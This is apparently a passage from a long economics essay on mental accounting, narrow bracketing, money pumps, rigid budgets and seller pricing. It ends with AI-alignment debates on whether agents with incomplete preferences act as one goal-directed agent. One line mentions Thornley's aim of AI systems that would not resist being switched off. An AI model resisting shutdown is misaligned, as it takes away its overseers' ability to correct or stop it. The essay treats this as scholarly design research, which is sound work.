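In a survey representative of the American population, with imaginary dollars, 66% chose the dominated pair in the original problem, but only 6% did when they saw the combined outcomes. In another problem, respondents first chose between nothing and a coin toss to win $600 or lose $500, and then between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss to lose either $1,000 or nothing. Half of them declined the first toss and accepted the second, so they would lose $1,000 or break even. The opposite choices would have lost $1,000 or won $100. When the survey showed respondents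 the totals, 29% still picked the worse combination, which Rabin and Weizsäcker could not explain well. This result means that narrow bracketing can't be the only source of dominated choices.

Their estimate of the share of people who bracket narrowly rose from about 83% in the 2007 working paper to 89% in the article published in 2009. The published estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the two figures are compatible. Both come from a model in which all respondents share one utility function and differ only in how they bracket, which is a strong assumption. A cruder calculation avoids this assumption. In two versions of the survey that offered the same combinations in different ways, broad bracketers could account for at most a third of the choices, whatever their tastes, as long as they preferred more money to less. The 89% is higher than the 67 to 78% that Ellis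 and Freeman found by classifying people individually, but narrow bracketers are a large majority in both studies.

Respondents who solved three maths problems chose dominated pairs slightly less often, but the gap was not statistically significant. Koch and Nafziger did find a link with low cognitive reflection. Cognitive reflection may matter more than the ability to calculate, since the sums are easy for anyone who thinks of doing them.

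We don't know how often such pairs of decisions arise outside experiments. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not study whether such pairs occur naturally or whether anyone could make a living by creating them. But they pointed out that if a person faces many varied decisions, one bad pair is enough to make her overall combination of choices dominated. She can therefore lose money even if no trader sets up the decisions.

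### Selling the second half of a job

A dominated choice is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less. In Fallucchi and Kaufmann's letter-decoding experiment, whether a choice was a mistake depended on how much the worker disliked the work. On average, people wanted $2.88 to decode 30 sequences instead of 15, but only $2.07 when the offer described the second 15 as extra. An employer who wanted 30 sequences could make half of them compulsory, call the rest extra and pay 81 cents less, a saving of 28%. A worker who would have asked for $2.88 but accepts $2.30 is 58 cents worse off by her own standards, though nobody could tell this from her choice alone.

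Fallucchi and Kaufmann summarise the effect as a difference of 13 to 28% in people's willingness to work. The effect was weaker for longer jobs. When the choice was between 30 and 45 sequences in total, the averages were $2.99 and $2.70, a gap of about 10%. The 13% figure matches a version that stated the total work but left a fixed $2 fee out of the pay, in which people asked for $2.50 instead of $2.88. All these averages exclude the roughly one-quarter of workers who gave inconsistent answers.

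An employer can exploit this without knowing any worker's tastes. He only has to know that the work gets more tiresome as it goes on, and to control how the job is divided and described. In a follow-up, Fallucchi and Kaufmann told some workers that the extra sequences would come after the required ones, and the average pay demanded rose from $2.70 to $2.96 in one comparison. Saying that the extra sequences would come first made almost no difference. The evidence that wording matters is weak, but it suggests that a more vivid description could reduce the employer's advantage.

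If the employer also varies the rate of pay, the mistake can become a dominated choice. Suppose a worker can decode up to 20 sequences at 10 cents each and up to 20 more at 15 cents each. She considers each offer separately, decodes 10 at the lower rate and 15 at the higher rate, and earns $3.25. She could have earned $3.50 for the same number of sequences by decoding 20 at the higher rate and five at the lower. The employer keeps the 25-cent difference without knowing how much she dislikes the work.

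### Can a trader pump money between accounts?

A money pump is a series of trades that returns someone to her starting position with less money. Separate accounts alone do not make this possible. Suppose the owner has stable preferences about the contents of each account, regardless of what the others hold, and accepts a trade only if it makes at least one account better off and none worse off. No series of such trades can leave her accounts with their original contents minus some money, because at least one account would then be worse off than at the start. She may still trade badly by other standards.

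The shopper with the films and meals seems easier to exploit, because his budgets drifted in the wrong direction as prices changed. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a measure for such cases, the money pump index. It expresses what a trader could extract from someone whose purchases violate GARP as a share of what that person spent. For two periods with prices p_1 and p_2 and purchases q_1 and q_2, it is

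[p_1 · (q_1 − q_2) + p_2 · (q_2 − q_1)] / (p_1 · q_1 + p_2 · q_2).

Each of the shopper's bundles cost him 10 and would have cost 8 in the other month. The index is therefore (2 + 2)/(10 + 10), or 20%.

To collect the 4, a trader would infer the shopper's preferences from his purchases. In the first month the shopper spent 10 on two films and four meals when he could have bought four films and two meals for 2 less. If he preferred what he bought, he would give up four films and two meals, plus almost 2 in cash, to get it. In the second month he would pay almost 2 to swap back. The trader has to be there both times with the right goods and know in advance which way the shopper's budgets will move.

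Echenique, Lee and Shum applied the index to supermarket scanner data on the food purchases of nearly 500 American households over two years. Most households violated GARP at some point, but the average pump would have extracted only about 6% of the spending involved, and they concluded that the violations were not severe. The shopper's 20% is large by comparison. But a household probably pays for most of its food from one account, so the 6% is little evidence of what people lose by keeping separate accounts for food and clothes.

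Applying the index to mental accounts has a more basic problem. The shopper may have bought more meals in the first month only because he had put more money in that budget. Suppose he likes films and meals equally and his utility is √(films × meals). Both bundles then give him √8, so he won't pay to swap one for the other and the pump fails. He still wastes money. In the first month, four films and two meals would have satisfied him equally for 8 instead of 10. In the second month, so would two films and four meals. He again loses 4 out of 20, but now the loss is a forgone gain. If a trader sold him the cheaper bundle for 9, both of them would benefit.

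A trader has a better opportunity if a good can move between accounts. Suppose a woman values a bottle of wine in her kitchen at $10 as part of her food budget, but would pay $20 for the same bottle as a present for a friend because her gift budget has more to spare. A trader buys the bottle for $12 and sells it back to her as a present for $18. Each account gains $2 by its own valuation, yet she ends up with the same bottle, now set aside as a present, and $6 less.

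The trick works only if she doesn't think of moving the bottle herself, or is reluctant to. If she would pay only $2 to avoid moving it, she won't pay anyone $6 to do it. The trader's profits also shrink with each round. Each sale takes cash out of the gift budget and adds some to the food budget, so she becomes less eager to buy wine as a present and less willing to sell it from the kitchen. Eventually her buying and selling prices meet, and he can gain nothing more unless she refills both budgets at the start of the next month.

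### Savings in the bank and debt on the card

Most people never meet a trader who exploits their separate accounts, but they can still forgo gains by keeping the accounts separate. Thaler's Mr. and Mrs. J kept their savings for a holiday home at 10% interest while borrowing $11,000 for a car at 15%. If they had bought the car with their savings and then put the equivalent of the loan instalments back into savings, they would have had about $1,100 more after three years.

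People also pass up smaller gains that are easy to take. Economists often measure impatience by asking whether a person would rather have some money now or more later. Suppose the choice is between $20 today and $21 in a month. Someone who can borrow at 14% a year should wait for the $21 however impatient she is, since she could borrow $20 today, repay it with about 23 cents of interest and keep the other 77 cents. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* tests whether people reason like this and reports evidence that they do not, even though all payments were made by instant bank transfer so that people could easily compare the offers with market rates. They seem to have considered the experiment's money separately from the rest of their finances, although the experimenters hid nothing from them.

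The best-known example outside the laboratory is holding credit card debt and savings at the same time. According to a 2013 paper by Irina Telyukova, 27% of American households in a 2001 survey owed significant sums on their cards while holding sizeable amounts in the bank. On average they paid about 14% on the debt and earned 1 or 2% on the deposits. At rates of 14% and 1%, a household with $3,000 of each would save $390 a year by using its deposits to repay the debt, so keeping both is a dominated choice in terms of money alone.

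Carol Bertaut, Michael Haliassos and Michael Reiter argued in 2009 that the debt may be worth what it costs. In their model, one part of the person, the accountant, decides how much of the card bill to pay, and the other, a less patient shopper, does the buying. The shopper can spend only up to the card's credit limit. If the accountant repays the debt, the shopper can run it up again, so the accountant leaves some of it unpaid to limit the shopper's spending.

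The $390 is a pure loss only if the shopper would not spend on the repaid card. Suppose the card in the example is at its limit and the accountant values whatever the shopper buys at half its price. If she repaid the debt and he spent all $3,000 of the freed credit, she would be paying the same card interest as before and would have no savings left. Keeping the debt would be the better plan if he would spend more than about a fifth of the freed credit.

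The accountant could ask the card company for a lower limit, which costs nothing. But if she used all her savings to repay the debt and then gave up the credit, she would have nothing for emergencies. Keeping the debt leaves her $3,000 in the bank. This works only if the shopper doesn't spend the savings too, so the theory depends on a barrier around the savings account that it doesn't explain.

Some evidence supports the idea. In a 2014 study of British households, John Gathergood and Jörg Weber found that about 12% had card and similar debt that they could have repaid immediately from their savings, £3,800 on average. These households tended to be better educated and more financially literate than others, so simple ignorance is an unlikely explanation, but they were also more prone to impulsive spending. Telyukova suggested a different reason for keeping both savings and debt, which is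 that people need cash for rent, repairs and other bills they can't pay by card, some of them unexpected. She estimated that this explains roughly half of the American households with both savings and card debt. Neither explanation covers everyone, and some households are presumably losing money and getting nothing in return.

The card company receives its interest in any of these cases. It only has to offer everyone the same card and wait. Unlike the trader with the wine, it does not have to know why a customer leaves her savings alone or control how she thinks about them.

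## When does a rigid budget protect its owner?

The traders and employers described above profited because people kept decisions or accounts apart, but sellers can also profit when a person readily moves money between accounts. If she takes money from her clothes budget whenever restaurant prices rise, a restaurant owner with no competitors nearby has a reason to raise them. Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026) argue in the preprint *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* that a fixed budget removes this reason, so even someone with perfect self-control might want one.

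### What a seller gains by raising his price

Suppose a seller has two units of a good that cost him nothing to supply, and a woman would pay up to $4 for each. If she has a fixed budget of $6, she buys both units at $3 each or one and a half at $4, and he collects $6 either way. A budget of b buys b/p units at price p, so his revenue is p × b/p = b at any price she will accept, as long as he has enough to sell. If she instead wants exactly two units, he can charge just under $4 each and collect almost $8.

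Burgh and colleagues call a buyer's spending rule "markup-proof" if the seller never gains by charging more than the price at which he sells everything he has. They proved that if her purchases don't jump as the price changes, her rule is markup-proof exactly when her spending never increases as the price rises. Among all such rules that keep her spending within b, the fixed budget buys her the most at every price. But the budget has to be tight to protect her. If she has $8 to spend and needs only two units, the seller can raise the price to $4 before she buys any less.

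The argument builds on *Competitive and Revenue-Optimal Pricing with Budgets* by Finster, Goldberg and Lock (2023), who studied markets with many goods and many buyers, where buyers have fixed budgets and value every unit of a good equally. They proved that a seller with no costs can't collect more from such buyers than he does at market-clearing prices. One application is online advertising, where businesses set a budget for the platform to spend. The result can fail if each further unit is worth less to a buyer than the one before, because she may then stop buying before her budget runs out.

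### A budget that follows prices

A buyer who revises her budget when prices change may be protected too. It depends on how easily she can replace one category of goods with another. Burgh and colleagues use a standard utility function in which

own-price elasticity = s(1 − w) + w,

where s is the elasticity of substitution between categories and w is the share of her income that she spends on the seller's category. The own-price elasticity is the percentage by which she cuts her purchases when the price rises by 1%. If it is above 1, she spends less in total as the price rises, and this happens exactly when s is above 1, meaning that the categories are substitutes. At s = 1 she spends constant shares, as with Cobb-Douglas preferences, and behaves as if her budget were fixed. If s is below 1, the categories are complements and she spends more as the price rises. A seller who could raise his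 price without limit would eventually collect almost her whole income.

Burgh and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer who has an income of $100 and cares equally about two categories, with s = 0.5. The first category's only seller has 50 units, no costs, and can't charge more than $9. Goods in the other category cost $1 each. At price p, a flexible buyer spends 100√p/(√p + 1) on the seller's goods, while a rigid buyer always spends $50. The table measures a buyer's well-being as the number of units of each good that would satisfy her as much as what she buys. The rigid buyer's well-being at $4 and $9 is not in the preprint, but it follows from the same utility function.

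| Price | Flexible: spending | Flexible: units | Flexible: well-being | Rigid: spending | Rigid: units | Rigid: well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50 | 50 | 50 | $50 | 50 | 50 |
| $4 | $66.70 | 16.7 | 22.2 | $50 | 12.5 | 20 |
| $9 | $75 | 8.3 | 12.5 | $50 | 5.6 | 10 |

The seller charges the flexible buyer $9 and collects $75. He collects $50 from the rigid buyer at any price between $1 and $9. Burgh and colleagues assume that he charges her $1, which makes her four times as well off as the flexible buyer.

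### Why would he charge the lower price?

At any given price, the flexible buyer does at least as well as the rigid one, because she could always have chosen to spend $50. At $9 the rigid buyer keeps $25 more for other things than the flexible one, but she is 20% worse off. A rigid budget can therefore help her only by making the seller charge less, and he has no reason to, since he earns the same at $1 as at $9. In one example from Finster and colleagues, three buyers spend the same total whether both goods cost 60 cents or 67, but the seller sells everything only at 60 cents. They point out that their theorem does not imply that he will choose 60 cents.

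Burgh and colleagues show that having other customers gives the seller some reason to limit his price. Suppose he has two customers, each with a $50 budget, and one will pay up to $4 a unit and the other up to $9. If he charges more than $4, he loses the first customer's whole $50 and gets nothing extra from the second. But he earns the same at every price between the market-clearing price and $4.

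If each unit costs the seller something to produce, he is no longer indifferent to the price. He collects $50 from the rigid buyer at any price, so he would rather make fewer units and charge more for each. At a cost of 50 cents a unit, his profit is $25 if he charges $1 and about $47 if he charges $9. Burgh and colleagues concede in an appendix that such a seller raises his price and sells less. They reply that he still can't collect more than the budget, and that costs are negligible for digital goods and for services with fixed capacity. The budget does limit his revenue, but the table shows that this doesn't make the buyer better off. Even a cost of one cent a unit is enough to make the seller prefer $9 to $1, though he gains only 44 cents.

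The buyer can correct for a small unit cost by reducing her budget slightly as the price rises. If each unit costs the seller a cent, she only has to spend about 45 cents less at $9 than at $1 to make the lower price more profitable for him. So the seller's indifference is not a serious objection when his costs are close to zero. If each unit costs him 50 cents, she would have to cut her spending to about $26 at a price of $9. She would want to spend $75 at that price, so the seller may doubt that she would carry out the threat.

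When the seller has positive costs, rigidity can also harm a buyer whom flexibility would have protected. Suppose that s is 2, so the categories are substitutes, and that each unit costs the seller 50 cents. His best price for a flexible buyer is then about $1.37, because she spends her money elsewhere if he charges more. For a rigid buyer it is $9. By the measure used in the table, the flexible buyer's well-being is about 43 and the rigid buyer's is about 22.

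### The buyer without a budget

Part of the case for budgets depends on what they are compared with. Burgh and colleagues assume at first that a person without mental accounts wants fixed quantities, such as a certain number of restaurant meals a month. But a person can treat money as fungible without wanting fixed quantities. In the preprint's own formula, she comes close to wanting them only if s is near zero and the category takes up little of her income. The preprint doesn't estimate s for real categories, so it doesn't show how many people would gain from rigidity even if costs were zero.

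Burgh and colleagues also ask when a person would choose to set budgets. Suppose she has $100 to spend on two categories. Goods in one will be worth $15 a unit to her and goods in the other $5, but she doesn't yet know which is which. If both cost $4 a unit, two budgets of $50 buy her goods worth $250. Without budgets she can spend everything on the better category, but they assume she then faces a higher price. At $6 a unit she again gets goods worth $250, so she should set budgets if being flexible would raise the price by more than 50%. If finding out which category is better takes effort, a smaller increase is enough to make budgets worthwhile.

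This comparison conflicts with the rest of their argument. The flexible buyer spends all $100 at any price up to $15, so by their own result the seller gains nothing by charging her more. They also assume she is too small a customer to affect prices, so her budget can't lower them. Her budget could lower the price she pays only if the seller recognised her and set a price for her alone, or if many customers kept similar budgets.

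They predict that people will keep stricter budgets where fewer sellers compete. Nobody has tested this, but they note that people mostly report budgets for things like dining out, entertainment and clothing, where many sellers usually compete.

### A budget that gives way

The seller also has to believe that the buyer will keep to her budget. Users of Money Dashboard overspent so much on eating out that a restaurant owner would have good reason to doubt that a customer will keep to hers.

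Suppose the buyer in the first example, with s = 0.5 and no costs, only partly enforces her budget. She starts with $50 in each category and moves money into the seller's category only when a dollar would do more than twice as much good there. With $50 in each, if the seller charges p dollars, her last dollar in his category is worth p times as much to her as her last dollar in the other. Her spending in his category stays at $50 until the price reaches $2, then rises to about $59 at $4 and $68 at $9. The seller therefore charges $9, as he would if she were fully flexible. Her reluctance to move money would protect her only if something else, such as a rival's price, kept him from charging more than $2.

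### Competition instead of rigidity

Even without a budget, competition can protect people with inconsistent preferences from a money pump. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a consumer who owns 3 units of consumption for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday. On any day, she gives later days half the weight of the present one, but she wrongly expects to be patient from tomorrow on. On Monday, she would like equal amounts for Tuesday and Wednesday. A trader with no competitors offers to swap her holdings for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which she finds just as good. On Tuesday she wants more for that day, so he swaps her remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than she started with.

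If many traders compete, they offer her one unit for one unit. On Monday she moves half a unit from Tuesday to Wednesday, on Tuesday she moves it back, and she ends up with the 3, 2 and 1 units she began with. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than her original endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour.

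The theorem requires her preferences to be time-separable, meaning that her satisfaction is a sum of separate terms for each period. As Selden and Wei (2015) explain in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, it also requires that consumers know current and future prices and that these don't change. They discuss Laibson and Yariv's own example of a loss without separability, in which a consumer cares on the first day only about what she will have on the third. On the second day, she would leave more for the third if she had less to spend, so on the first day she is better off giving some of her wealth away. Selden and Wei also found that, in their model, competition protects people from such losses even without separability if their tastes change in such a way that a single unchanging utility function still explains everything they end up consuming.

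The theorem is about preferences that change over time, not accounts a person keeps at the same time, but similar reasoning applies to the woman who valued wine at $10 in her kitchen and $20 as a present. If traders compete and the bottle costs $15 everywhere, she can sell it from the kitchen and buy it back as a present for the same price. She gains nothing, but she doesn't lose the $6 that a single trader took from her.

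Trading costs weaken this protection. In the 2004 version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson concluded that with such costs a money pump is plausible only if people mispredict their own behaviour, as the consumer in the example does. If she paid a fee on both Monday and Tuesday, she would end up poorer, whereas someone who refused to move anything between days would keep her 3, 2 and 1.

### Which threats a budget can meet

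A rigid budget protects its owner more from her own later temptation than from sellers, and competition doesn't remove that temptation. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with amounts of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 for three days. In a competitive market she ends up with 3, 2 and 1, even if she foresees her own impatience. Nobody has cheated her, but on each of the three days she would have preferred the original amounts. She would keep those amounts if she could lock away each day's share in advance. Laibson warns that this works only if no third party will help her undo the arrangement, and that a plan she can't reverse is risky if she may have made a mistake.

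People who underestimate their impatience may not look for a rigid budget. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe competing lenders who offer loans to impatient borrowers. A borrower who fully understands her impatience gets a contract with a single repayment schedule, which she can't put off. One who slightly underestimates it gets a contract with cheap early repayment and an expensive option to delay. She expects to repay early, so she tends to borrow too much, and then she chooses to delay. The lenders make no profit overall, but she is still worse off than she would be with the rigid contract.

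A rigid budget still hurts its owner when a price rises for reasons unrelated to her, such as a bad harvest. With the tastes in the table, a rise from $1 to $4 leaves her about 10% worse off than if she had revised the budget.

A budget protects only the spending that its owner counts against it. Laibson cites an experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan sold goods on eBay. Revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, when they charged $3.99 for it, so bidders took only part of the charge into account. Laibson also priced a printer that cost $29.99 with its first set of cartridges. Printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost another $2,400, but in one survey only 3% of buyers said they had known the price of ink per page when they bought their printer. Someone with a strict $30 printer budget could buy this one and still face the whole cost of the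 ink.

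## Is such an agent one goal-directed agent or several?

One could describe a person with partly enforced budgets as one agent with several accounts, or as several agents who share the same money and each care about one account. Researchers in the theory of agents, many of whom want to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, have debated when such a group amounts to one agent with one goal.

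### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued that a financial market as a whole need not be maximising anything. A common view is that it must be, because it is very hard to make a sure profit at the market's expense. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell restated his argument and then rejected it.

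The argument applies easily to a household. Suppose two people manage its $100. One cares only about the food account, the other only about the clothes account, and each can veto any change. If the accounts hold $60 for food and $40 for clothes (60/40), the food manager vetoes a move to 50/50 because it would take $10 from food. If they had started at 50/50, the clothes manager would have vetoed a move to 60/40. The household therefore refuses the same trade in both directions. As noted above, no trader can pump money out of a household that never lets either account shrink.

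The household's preferences are incomplete, because indifference can't explain all its refusals to swap. It would refuse to swap between 60/40 and 50/50, or between 60/40 and 51/51, in either direction, but it would gladly take 51/51 in place of 50/50. If every refusal meant indifference, a utility function over the household's holdings would have to give 60/40 the same value as both 50/50 and 51/51, while valuing 51/51 above 50/50, which is impossible.

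Wentworth also argued the converse, that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit behaves like some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes. The committee is therefore a convenient description of how a system behaves, but weak evidence that the system contains several agents. For example, a man who never gets round to moving his money forgoes the same transfers that the two managers refuse, even though he has no conflicting agents inside him.

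### Trading vetoes in advance

Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that he had overlooked the fact that the members of a committee can sign contracts. Soares later wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Suppose that in January the household could turn $10 of clothes money into $20 of food money, and that in February it could turn $10 of food money into $20 of clothes money. The managers would veto both exchanges, but if they agreed beforehand to allow both, each account would gain $10.

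Offers do not always balance so neatly, and Wentworth and Lorell dealt with this by letting the contract depend on chance. In their example, they choose a pizza together. Wentworth's utility is 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy, while Lorell's is 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. If they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

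Suppose the two men have a one in four chance of having mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a three in four chance of having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. If both always gave up these vetoes, Lorell's average utility would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose his anchovy so often. If Lorell gives up his veto only a third of the time, while the other man always gives up his, they eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom. Each man's average is then 0.25 above where it started.

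They claim that a contract like this exists whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third option against either. If no three options are related in this way, the committee's preferences already fit a utility function. A committee therefore has a reason to keep making agreements until it behaves like a single utility maximiser.

Wentworth and Lorell listed several weak points themselves. Members who disagree about which offers are likely may find no terms that suit them both, and bargaining can break down. The members also have to be far-sighted when they sign the contract and short-sighted when they trade. That is odd in a person, though less so if a designer or evolution, for example, shapes the preferences beforehand.

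### Other ways to decide

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that would not resist being switched off, so the argument threatened his plan. He replied that the argument counts only against one decision rule, a veto applied to each trade separately.

Suppose the household at 60/40 can move to 50/50, and from there to 61/41. Managers who consider one trade at a time refuse the first move, so they never gain the extra dollar in each account. If they looked ahead, they would compare 61/41 with 60/40 and make both moves, even without a contract that completes their preferences.

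Looking ahead also helps an agent that sometimes accepts a trade between options it can't rank. Suppose it moves from 60/40 to 50/50 and is then offered 59/39. It has no preference between 50/50 and 59/39, so it might accept and end up with a dollar less in each account than it started with. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent stays at 50/50, which doesn't go against its preferences.

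An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming may still miss a gain. Thornley compared this to not buying a lottery ticket that turns out to win, and pointed out that an agent unaware of its loss has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objected that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will get. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat the first move as a lottery. If there is an even chance that 61/41 will be on offer later, the household compares 60/40 with an even chance of 61/41 or 50/50. If the household can't rank these, neither choice is a mistake.

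Sami Petersen turned this reply into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). In Petersen's terms, an agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The two managers with vetoes are unexploitable but not opportunistic, since they miss the exchanges in January and February. Many arguments that an agent without a utility function must be losing out don't clearly distinguish these two properties.

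Petersen's rule for choosing builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argued that preferences can be rational without being complete, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Petersen's agent looks at the plans it now finds acceptable and drops any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that an agent that uses this rule and plans backwards from the end is unexploitable and opportunistic, even if it is uncertain about later events.

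Such an agent might still settle one unranked pair after another until it behaved as if it ranked everything. Petersen responds with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay all along. Still, an observer of any single run couldn't distinguish it from a mule that prefers hay. When an agent encounters options it had never thought of, its preferences may become somewhat more complete, but Petersen proved a limit on how complete they can become this way.

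### Options that are no longer there

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule both take account of options that the agent can no longer have. Johan Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he argues that rationality does require complete preferences. One of his assumptions is decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticises this principle as very restrictive.

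In a reply to Thornley, Gustafsson explained that the household at 50/50 has no reason now to rule out 59/39, even if it remembers that it once had 60/40, because 60/40 is gone and 59/39 is no worse than anything it can still choose. He added that wanting to avoid the loss can't by itself justify the policy, because having complete preferences would avoid it too.

He may be right about what a rational agent has reason to do, but the dispute was over whether an agent following the policy would lose anything, and his objection does not show that it would. The objection does raise the question of what will make the agent stick to its policy when it has to act, which is also a problem for a budget that nobody enforces.

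### Free, sealed and costly transfers

None of these writers discusses transfer costs, but we can work out what the costs imply. In the earlier example, a woman has 100 units to divide between food money, f, and leisure money, l, and her utility is ln f + ln l.

If moving money costs her nothing, she ends up at 50/50 wherever she starts, and her choices maximise a single function of her final holdings. This is because she can move money for free and also judges food money and leisure money by a common standard. The two managers could have moved money for free as well, but they lacked a common standard.

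If she can't move money at all, she keeps whatever division she started with. She may have the same single standard in mind, but it doesn't affect how her money is divided. She and the two managers look exactly alike in refusing to move money.

With a transfer cost, as in Bayraktar and Han's model, she maximises

ln f + ln l − τ × (units moved),

where τ is the discomfort of moving one unit. At a τ of 0.01, as before, she stops at 61.8/38.2 if she starts from 70/30 and at 38.2/61.8 if she starts from 30/70, although she could have reached any division in either case. So she maximises one function if transfers count as part of the outcome, but over final holdings alone her choice depends on where she started.

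As with the managers, indifference can't explain this. She won't swap 60/40 for 51/51, because that would raise her utility by only 0.08 and cause her at least 0.09 in discomfort. She won't make the reverse swap either, and she prefers 51/51 to 50/50. But unlike the managers, she moved from 70/30, a change the manager in charge of food would have vetoed.

As long as her tastes stay the same, no trader can pump money from her. She trades only when ln f + ln l rises by more than her discomfort, so no series of trades can return her to her starting point with less money. It is less clear whether she takes every sure gain. Suppose she can go from 60/40 to 50/50 and then to 61/41. The two moves together would raise ln f + ln l by about 0.04 but cause nearly 0.2 of discomfort, so she refuses even if she foresees both. She has passed up an extra unit in each account, but if her discomfort is a real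 loss, she is no worse off for refusing. She would accept if she minded only the net change and not each move.

### Is it cheating to count transfers?

Once transfers count as outcomes, there seems to be no reason to exclude anything else. Even the agent in the classic money pump, which pays three cents to end up where it began, maximises a function of histories that gives 1 to the history it follows and 0 to all the others. Almost any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so saying that an agent maximises one is uninformative. Blow and Crawford's model has the same problem when every good has its own account.

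The claim about the woman is more testable than an arbitrary list of values for histories, which could fit anything she did. It adds only one number, τ, to her tastes, and τ has to be the same wherever she starts. After seeing her move from 70/30 to 61.8/38.2, we can predict that she would stop at the same place if she started from 80/20 or 90/10, and that she would not move from 55/45. If she did anything else, we would have to reject the function.

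### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. For a given utility function U, they consider every average level of utility that the agent could reach. For each level they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. These "maximum entropy" policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence. The goal-directedness of the agent's actual policy π towards U is

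MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is the information a decision depends on, |D| is the number of options, and m is the maximum entropy policy that best predicts the agent. E_π is the average over what the agent actually does. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the agent than random guessing would.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would get the same score,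 because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from consistently thwarting it.

If nobody knows the agent's goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a set of candidate utility functions, so the result depends heavily on the choice of candidates. They point out that if the set is rich enough, any agent that never acts at random gets the top score for some goal defined over its own actions. This is the problem of histories again, since moving money is an action. They solve it by defining goals over other things, such as where the agent ends up. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated utility functions. The woman with the transfer cost needs this alternative, because the first solution would leave out her transfers, which explain her behaviour.

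Suppose she gets offers to move from 60/40 to 50/50, from 50/50 to 60/40, and from 70/30 to 60/40. With τ at 0.01, she refuses the first two and accepts the third, because it raises her utility by 0.13, more than the 0.10 she loses by making the transfer. The table gives the score per decision when a third or a twentieth of the offers are the kind she accepts and the rest are split equally between the other two kinds. MacDermott and colleagues do not define their measure for committees, so the row for the managers is based on the assumption that they veto every transfer except for errors, which occur at the constant rate that best fits her choices.

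| Model of the woman | Accepts 1 offer in 3 | Accepts 1 offer in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single function of final holdings | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Two managers with vetoes | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| One function with a transfer cost | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When she seldom gets an offer good enough to accept, modelling her as two agents predicts her choices better than any single function of her final holdings, but the single function does better once such offers make up more than about 23% of the total. Her tastes and reluctance are the same in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure depends in this way on the situations an agent encounters.

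The function with a transfer cost predicts her best in both cases, even after we penalise flexibility. There are eight ways to answer the three offers. An arbitrary function of histories fits all eight, so it scores zero on a measure like Selten's. If we know her tastes but not τ, the function with a transfer cost fits three of the eight, including the answers she gives. The managers fit only one and a function of final holdings without ties fits four, but neither fits her answers. In practice a researcher would also have to estimate her tastes, which would make the function with a transfer cost more flexible and its success less impressive.

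The best-fitting goal may also not be the agent's real one. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area on a small grid from one square to four. As the area grew, an agent that headed for it optimally scored lower for its true goal, because that goal became easier to reach by accident. The agent still scored high for some goal, because it always went to the nearest target squares and looked as if it wanted only those. Similarly, someone who saw the woman only when she started with too much food money might conclude that she wanted exactly 61.8/38.2. They would discover their mistake when she started at 50/50 and stayed there.

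### What an arbiter would have to enforce

The two managers could become one agent if an arbiter decided how much a dollar of food money is worth in clothes money. The arbiter would have to apply the same rate whichever account was fuller, and carry out transfers even when one manager objected at the time. Otherwise the household's final holdings would still depend on how its money was first split between the accounts.

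An agreement between the managers can replace the arbiter only if both keep it. In February, the food manager already has the $20 from January's exchange, and keeping his promise will cost him $10, so he will use his veto unless something stops him. The clothes manager can foresee this, so she uses her veto in January, which leaves them no better off than they were without the agreement.

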